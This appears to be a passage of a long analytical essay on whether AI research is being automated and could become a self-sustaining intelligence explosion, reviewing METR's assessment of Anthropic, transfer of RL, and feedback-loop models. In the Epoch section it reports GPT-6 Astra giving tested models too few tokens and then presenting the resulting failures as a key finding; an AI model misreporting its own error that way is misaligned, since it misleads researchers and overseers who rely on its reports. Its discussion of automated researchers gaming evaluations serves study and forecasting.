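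Better choice of experiments raises the ceiling because it acts like extra experimental compute. In the formula above, a multiplier of 2.3 multiplies K instead of L, so at σ = 0.5 the ceiling rises from 2 to 4.6. If AI kept improving at this skill, the ceiling would keep rising even with a fixed stock of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation used to forecast AI progress, the share of runs in which better research judgement alone sustained an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation.

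They also found signs that thinking can replace some experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Having it keep thinking while experiments ran raised its efficiency by a further 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the margin of error for the efficiency gain includes zero. Models are learning more slowly to do without experiments altogether. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, the best had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of it until late 2030.

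The models' lead over the experts looks larger when measured by the multiplier than by final scores. Measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, Opus 5.5's final scores were only 14% better than the experts', and the models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Progress is often slow late in a run, so a model can reach the expert's final score in half the time and then improve on it only slightly.

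Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the models problems with a clear measure of success. When they hid the measure on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see the measure. Still, real research often lacks such a measure. It also involves choosing which problem to work on, which the models did not have to do, and running many experiments at once on thousands of chips.

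None of the 540 classified solutions from AI models contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so the tasks may simply have rewarded skilled use of known methods. A multiplier that comes from using known methods might stop rising once those methods run out.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think new experiments would now be more useful than further modelling. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress each group makes. If groups with little compute do almost as well as the others, a shortage of experiments is a weak constraint. They also propose testing how many of the algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. That would help show which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is closer to the truth, but only a few developers have enough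 chips to run this test at frontier scale.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well as compute. Human researchers are expensive, so a company could use AI agents instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling an input may be too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 41% at σ = 1, and no manager could reliably tell those apart. Increasing labour a hundredfold doubles effort at σ = 0.5 and raises it tenfold at σ = 1. A company can test an increase that large by running a hundred times as many AI agents, although it can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial.

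A developer could give the same research problems to 1, 10 and 100 agents with a fixed budget of chip time, then repeat the trial with ten times the budget. Past data cannot replace this trial because leading developers have kept adding chips, and Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing about fourfold a year.

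## Would the gains extend beyond tasks with checkable answers?

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the result, as in coding and mathematics. If software gains stay concentrated there, an explosion might produce AI systems excellent at making training more efficient but far less capable of running a company or developing a drug. The acceleration might also stall, because some parts of AI research depend on judgements that no program can score.

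### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes them useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithms could improve ever faster whatever happened to broad capability.

Better algorithms still raise broad capability to some extent. Its growth rate is

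g_broad = ε × g_A,

where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and ε, the pass-through, is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. If ε stays constant, the two accelerate together. If ε falls as algorithms improve, broad capability accelerates only while g_A rises faster than ε falls.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress by 15% but reduces the pass-through by 20%. Broad progress then slows by 8% with each doubling, since 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92.

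| Doublings of efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pass-through | Pace of broad progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why the pass-through might fall. Computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to surpass human researchers at improving algorithms, while a lack of data could hold it back in other practical fields. They admit that dividing the fields this cleanly is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would more plausibly cover everything that is easy to verify, including much of mathematics and most coding. It would therefore affect the economy, though very unevenly, and might later spill over into other work.

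Their best guess is that gains have carried over to general capability at a roughly constant rate, because scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen steadily with training compute over many orders of magnitude. But benchmarks consist largely of questions with checkable answers, so the trend is weak evidence about work that is hard to score.

### Which parts of AI research can a program score?

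A program can measure a kernel's speed or a model's loss, but it can't determine which problem deserves a month of compute or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in speeding up inference, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

If progress needs both kinds of work, improving only one of them soon stops paying. They illustrate this with two processes whose compute costs add up:

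1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Here A is overall efficiency, and AI improves only A₂. If each process initially accounts for half the cost, making the second one ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55% of its original level. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5%. Overall efficiency cannot more than double, because the first process's half of the cost remains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the first process too.

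AI agents have done very well in some research experiments with a clear numerical target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train faults such as deception out of another model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used safety benchmarks to guide its next attempt. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents had not merely exploited quirks of the original benchmarks or model. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

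Models can fall short even when a task has a numerical target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether frontier models could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This bar was much higher than the one day of human work with which Chen and colleagues compared their agents, because a published technique has usually succeeded where many other ideas failed. The result also concerns only one technique, but it suggests that models are better at improving a measured result with familiar methods than at finding new methods.

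### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work that people have to judge. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October, when Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders then checked the results against a list of requirements that Epoch AI would apply to its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

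*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that checked only whether the experiment had run would have missed the error, and an automated research team could have planned its next experiments around the false finding.

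In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's capability index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that would have to judge its own research.

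The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks don't measure something important about this work. The percentages are harder to interpret, because they count requirements met and the remaining ones may be the most difficult. On the other hand, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and removing tasks that models have mastered makes progress look smaller than it is.

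### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR found a similar divide. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

METR also had models design new evaluations of AI systems and score philosophical arguments, two tasks that relied on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers, who scored the evaluations, considered none of them useful. The models also scored the arguments less well than humans did.

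Evaluation design would matter especially in an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers would optimise whatever their evaluations measured. Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably an evaluation could clear that bar and still not be one METR would use. The ratings don't show how fast models are improving, so they can't show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

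OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The tasks in that suite were easier to do as well as easier to check, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap arises because the employees' tasks are harder to score.

Results from the wider economy give some reason to expect broad capability to keep rising. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a benchmark in which people compare an AI agent's work on a project with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, partly because of a better scaffold. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer,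 but finds it well behind them in some important areas.

### How far RL transfers

These improvements do not show that practice on checkable tasks makes models better at everything else, since developers also buy practice tasks for office work and pretraining improved in 2026. To find out how far RL transfers, researchers have to train a model in one field and test it in others.

Cheng and colleagues did this with their mathematics-trained Qwen3 model and with Google's slightly smaller Gemma 3. RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems made both models better at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields, one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen3's training improved its coding but did not produce gains in every other field. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on worked mathematics solutions made it worse on every test outside mathematics.

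To look for an explanation, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen3 used on 240 questions, sampling 16 answers to each before RL and 16 after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of the later answers, the model used a strategy absent from its 16 earlier answers to the same question, though a larger sample might have included it. In their account, RL makes the strategies that succeed in training more likely on other problems too. This helps when a new task suits one of those strategies and hurts when it needs one that training has made rare.

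The models were small and the runs were short. Leading developers train on a much wider range of tasks, which should make some useful strategy more likely to carry over. But even some people who expect an intelligence explosion are cautious about transfer. In the September essay for Forethought, Davidson writes that generalisation from RL "still seems to be fairly limited". If it stays that way, he thinks developers may have to construct data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it.

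### The argument for real-world problems

Some critics accept that AI research may be automated but doubt that general superintelligence would soon follow. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems need practice on real problems, which a data centre alone cannot supply. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated data centre to improve its scores on its own tests without gaining the abilities those tests were meant to measure.

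He draws on two earlier versions of the argument. Dwarkesh Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI improves through use across the economy. Herbie Bradley, in a series of tweets, objects to the idea that superintelligence can develop inside AI companies without outside help.

Reed observes that models become good at what they practise. Coding was unusually easy to practise because programs are text, so the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning a job from such material to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. A model can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion and still play it badly. More efficient learning algorithms would need less data, but Reed points out that they would not help where the relevant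 data does not exist.

Simulations might fill the gap, but Reed sees two obstacles. The first is that AI systems that don't understand a job can't tell whether a simulation of it rewards the right behaviour. Even in coding, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The second, an idea Reed credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will buy or how voters will respond until they do, so no simulation can extract those preferences in advance.

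A developer could instead build a system that learned quickly on the job. Reed replies that automated researchers would still need varied, real problems to find out which learning method worked best.

Reed's objection is strongest for politics, business and war, where success depends on how other people react. It is weaker for AI research, because a data centre full of AI researchers contains real examples of the work. They can test whether a new training method produces a better model, although judging "better" takes care. The objection therefore allows for a narrow acceleration, and mainly concerns how quickly that would produce broad capability.

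### Davidson's reply

Davidson agrees that a network trained during the explosion could not immediately do every job. He argues that this matters little, because the explosion would also produce much better learning algorithms, which transfer to new tasks better than trained networks do. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people can also use it to learn string theory.

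Davidson also proposes that AI researchers develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test whether it transfers to very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software. They would add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the method until it transferred well. He thinks this would put AI companies in a far stronger position than evolution, which never selected human learning for its usefulness in modern jobs.

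These examples support a weaker claim. Chess and Go both have exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator that takes very little compute to run, so AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself. Its success shows that a learning method can transfer between two checkable tasks, but whether methods transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones is still unknown. The Transformer worked in very different fields, but developers had to supply large amounts of data in each. Human learning is the best example of efficient learning across many fields, but it evolved in a physical and social world full of delayed and ambiguous feedback, and only later proved useful for abstract problems. An algorithm developed in a data centre would have to transfer in the opposite direction, from abstract problems to the physical and social world.

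Davidson's proposed tests could catch some failures of this kind, but only if they included tasks with poor feedback. If every digital task had a reliable grader, the winning algorithm might depend on having one, and the tests would not reveal it. Researchers could delay the scores, add errors to them or withhold them during learning. They would still need a reliable way to judge the final result, which is easier to find for a game than for the management of a company.

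In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it, and reported that current models struggle to learn from experience. Davidson expects the explosion to fix that weakness, so the result does not refute him. He is unsure whether training from scratch will become as efficient as human learning, but he sees other routes, including better learning within a task and synthetic data.

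Davidson and Reed agree that AI would still need real-world data to master most jobs, but they disagree about how much it would need and how long collecting it would take. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. Companies might refuse to share this data because it gives them a competitive advantage. Davidson expects AI companies to pay very high prices for the data or offer each firm a private model that its competitors can't use. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

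The 300 years would consist of 1,000 separate records, none longer than four months. That might be enough to learn bookkeeping, where the results of most decisions appear quickly. But no record would cover a drug trial or large construction project from beginning to end. Older documents could supply some of the missing information, but Reed objects that they usually describe the work without recording how people did it. For jobs with slow results, even a very efficient learner might have to wait for those results.

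## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at leading developers, while people still chose most of the research directions. Any feedback should therefore have begun to show up in the data, which concern three quantities. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful work. Software progress speeds up by less, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Progress in overall capabilities usually speeds up by even less, because it also depends on training compute, which research does not supply. Benchmarks give some measure of overall capabilities, but most figures for labour uplift come from asking staff.

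### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of its figures. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

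METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
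| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in a year. Some reasonable choices of analysis give 1.1, which falls outside the statistical interval, so the interval understates the uncertainty. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

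The evidence for a steeper trend depends a good deal on the unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same trend before and after. Such a jump could have come from one unusually large training run. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

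METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL around that time, which could be one such factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

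### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore check the arguments about the AECI but not the 80% figure.

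The missing evidence might not have settled the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Most of its evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it could not establish how far the acceleration extends to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic was still adding chips quickly, so the finding is weak evidence about a developer that couldn't add them as fast.

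Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. A private version of Anthropic's report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters mainly for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling.

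### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in four steps, each with its own assumption. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

1. AI has roughly doubled the pace at which effective compute grows. This assumes that the AECI tracks effective compute, and that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration.
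2. Training compute grows no faster than before, so software has to supply all the extra progress. If software used to supply half of the growth, measured in doublings, it now has to advance three times as fast. If it used to supply two thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. Labour and experimental compute matter equally, and experimental compute has stayed on its old trend. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or between four- and ninefold.
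4. Ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so it takes a growing uplift just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the uplift needed at about 10.

A tenfold labour uplift is a larger gain than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Cotra also notes that Anthropic staff report a roughly twelvefold uplift from the internal models. The agreement between this informal self-report and a very rough calculation is weak evidence.

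Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. The table leaves out the last step. It assumes that software's old share was half and, in every row except the third, that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

| Measured pace of progress | Pace due to AI | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2, all due to AI | 2 | 3 | 9 |
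| 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 15 |

The fourth step is also uncertain. If r, the returns to software research, were 1.2, maintaining the new pace would take 78% more research effort after each doubling of software beyond the old trend. If experimental compute stayed on its old trend, that would require about three times as much labour. Starting from an uplift of 6, an uplift of 10 would be enough for less than one such doubling. On these assumptions, the true figure could be well above 10.

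### What Anthropic's own figures show

Anthropic published much of its internal data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The table adds the later figure of 12 that Cotra mentions.

| Quantity | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Measured |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8× | Measured, in lines |
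| Speed-up of a small training program, April 2026 | About 52× | Measured, on a fixed task |
| How often Claude chose a better next research step than the researcher, April 2026 | 64% | Judged by another Claude |
| Output with Mythos Preview against no AI, March 2026 | About 4× | Self-reported, median of 130 staff |
| Uplift from internal models, autumn 2026 | About 12× | Self-reported, informally |

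Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code before February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code as a preview. The amount of code has risen sharply since then, but lines of code are an input to research, and Anthropic says the 8× figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does work that people would have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

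In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much the increase in code raised research value, and concluded that the uplift was plausibly above 2x, depending on how much code matters relative to the rest of a researcher's work. For example, if research output is proportional to code raised to some power and the rest of the work is unchanged, eight times as much code doubles output when the power is one third and multiplies it by 2.8 when the power is one half. The true gain would be lower if researchers were writing code of little use, for instance because they enjoy working this way.

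Self-reports are higher, but there are good reasons to discount them. Anthropic thought the true uplift in March was somewhat below the 4× its staff reported. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing that people answer such surveys poorly. Respondents can also interpret the question differently. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines a fourfold acceleration of labour strictly: the company would be just as happy to have no AI if its staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that the models Anthropic had at the time provided that much acceleration. A researcher who finishes a coding project in a quarter of the time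 could honestly report 4× without meeting this definition.

Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a follow-up, METR (2026) cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

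Anthropic's test of research decisions comes closest to measuring the judgement that automated research would need. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction, showed each model only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The increase is better evidence that Claude's judgement has improved, though a Claude judge might also favour the kind of suggestion that newer Claude models make.

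In the longest autonomous project Anthropic describes, agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

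The direct evidence supports an uplift of at least 2x by mid-2026, and perhaps considerably more, but it doesn't establish 10x. Some of the difference could come from improvements in models between the summer and November, and more of it from Cotra's assumption that experimental compute stayed on its old trend.

### Tadepalli's reply: who supplied the chips?

When AI lets researchers try more ideas, a company has a reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic probably did this, and that it reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out experimental compute, which is a separate use of chips.

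Tadepalli borrows a model from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45.

In this model, the pace of progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, including AI labour, and C is research compute. Because the exponents sum to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If AI multiplies labour by 4 and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If compute also rises fourfold, it contributes another factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9, and progress speeds up fourfold.

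In this model, the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/C)^0.55. If L rises fourfold, that benefit rises, and it returns to its old level only once C has also risen fourfold. A company that faces a constant price for compute and values progress as much as before would therefore increase compute in proportion to labour.

The contributions of labour and compute multiply, so their shares are calculated from their logarithms, which gives 55% for labour and 45% for compute. If AI and the compute bought to go with it together account for METR's 80%, AI alone accounts for 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. The next table shows the results if the company adjusts only part of the way after a fourfold labour uplift.

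| Research compute multiplied by | Software progress multiplied by | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 57% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 44% |

It seems unlikely to me that any developer short of chips would fully adjust within a year, since it would have to buy more compute for research or take it from training and serving customers.

 Rising prices for chips would also make it worthwhile to stop earlier. AI's share then lies somewhere between Tadepalli's figure and METR's.

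The argument works only if research compute has also grown faster than before, since it was already growing in the earlier period. Epoch AI's Josh You found that Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold a year, but that figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it does not show whether growth in research compute sped up. Anthropic has since proposed that developers report how they allocate their compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of its own allocation. Testing Tadepalli's claim would require a series of such figures that starts before October 2025.

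If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's third step doesn't hold. When labour and research compute rise together, the labour uplift needed equals the software speed-up rather than its square. For a measured pace of 1.9, the required uplift falls from 6 to 2.4, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate than an uplift of 10.

### What this means with compute fixed

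AI arguably deserves credit for the extra chips too, because Anthropic would not have wanted them without it. That is a reasonable account of what happened at Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to a developer whose stock of chips is fixed. In Tadepalli's model, such a developer gets a speed-up of 2.1 from a fourfold labour uplift, and would need an uplift of about 12 to reach 4. The speed-up would be lower if labour is a poorer substitute for compute than the model assumes. For example, it would be 1.6 with equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

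The old pace of progress also depended on growing compute. Suppose software used to supply half of the growth in effective compute and now advances 2.4 times as fast. If training compute stopped growing, the overall pace would be only 1.2 times the old one. Software progress would also slow, because research compute would no longer grow to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. METR's doubling therefore reflects both AI and hardware growth, and it must be reduced substantially before it is applied to a software-only explosion. Whether the remaining speedup could sustain itself depends on how quickly labour uplift keeps rising.

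### Is the acceleration visible in public data?

Progress on public benchmarks sped up before AI could have done much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics scores. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

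This shows that a new training method can double the speed of progress, which supports METR's caution about what caused Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The fourth, from a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a set-up that recent RL has not targeted, though Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

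A more direct test is whether people are making discoveries faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes of pace in public records from three fields. Reports of security flaws had risen steeply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. Mathematics had probably sped up, but METR found it hard to measure. In 2026, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration.

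The records closest to AI research showed no clear acceleration. METR followed seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including these:

- In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Improvements had come regularly since September 2025, possibly with help from AI that nobody credited.
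- In a similar contest with an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which is not unusual by the contest's past standards.
- Stockfish, the chess engine behind the best estimate of r, kept improving at about its usual rate. Its developers credited a language model with a single change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", given how well AI had done on individual optimisation problems. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of a training program makes it more puzzling. The different starting points probably explain part of the contrast. Anthropic gives Claude untuned code, which a skilled researcher can make four times as fast in a working day, whereas competitors have been removing waste from the nanoGPT code for two years. AI may be far faster than people at finding known improvements but not yet much better at finding new ones.

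Secrecy and differences in spending could also explain why public records are flat, even if AI is greatly accelerating research inside companies. Developers have good reason to keep algorithmic discoveries to themselves, and Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model will help with building frontier language models. Companies have also spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, while volunteers run most of the public optimisation contests. The nanoGPT speedrun would be a good test of whether there is a large internal acceleration, because its hardware is fixed and anyone can check the times. A developer could run its best internal model on it with a large budget and publish only the resulting record, without revealing how it trains its own models.

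## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a speed-up of that size. Anthropic also hired researchers and added chips throughout the period, and an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without further hiring or more chips.

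Suppose r is 1 and parallel researchers never duplicate one another's work. The percentage growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to research effort divided by efficiency. If AI makes a fixed workforce four times as productive and then improves no further, the growth rate quadruples immediately. It then declines as the remaining ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old level once the software is four times as efficient.

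Public discussion often conflates faster progress with self-sustaining progress. METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution of AI to its own development, while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against equating automated tasks with automated research, or faster progress with an intelligence explosion. He points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster.

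### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Let A be software efficiency, D the amount of efficiency that research adds each year, and C the capability of AI models. With human labour and chips fixed, software progress accelerates if

ε_DA + ε_DC × ε_CA > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of existing efficiency on further discovery, which is low when ideas are getting harder to find. The second term is the feedback through AI, where a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by ε_CA per cent, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by ε_DC per cent.

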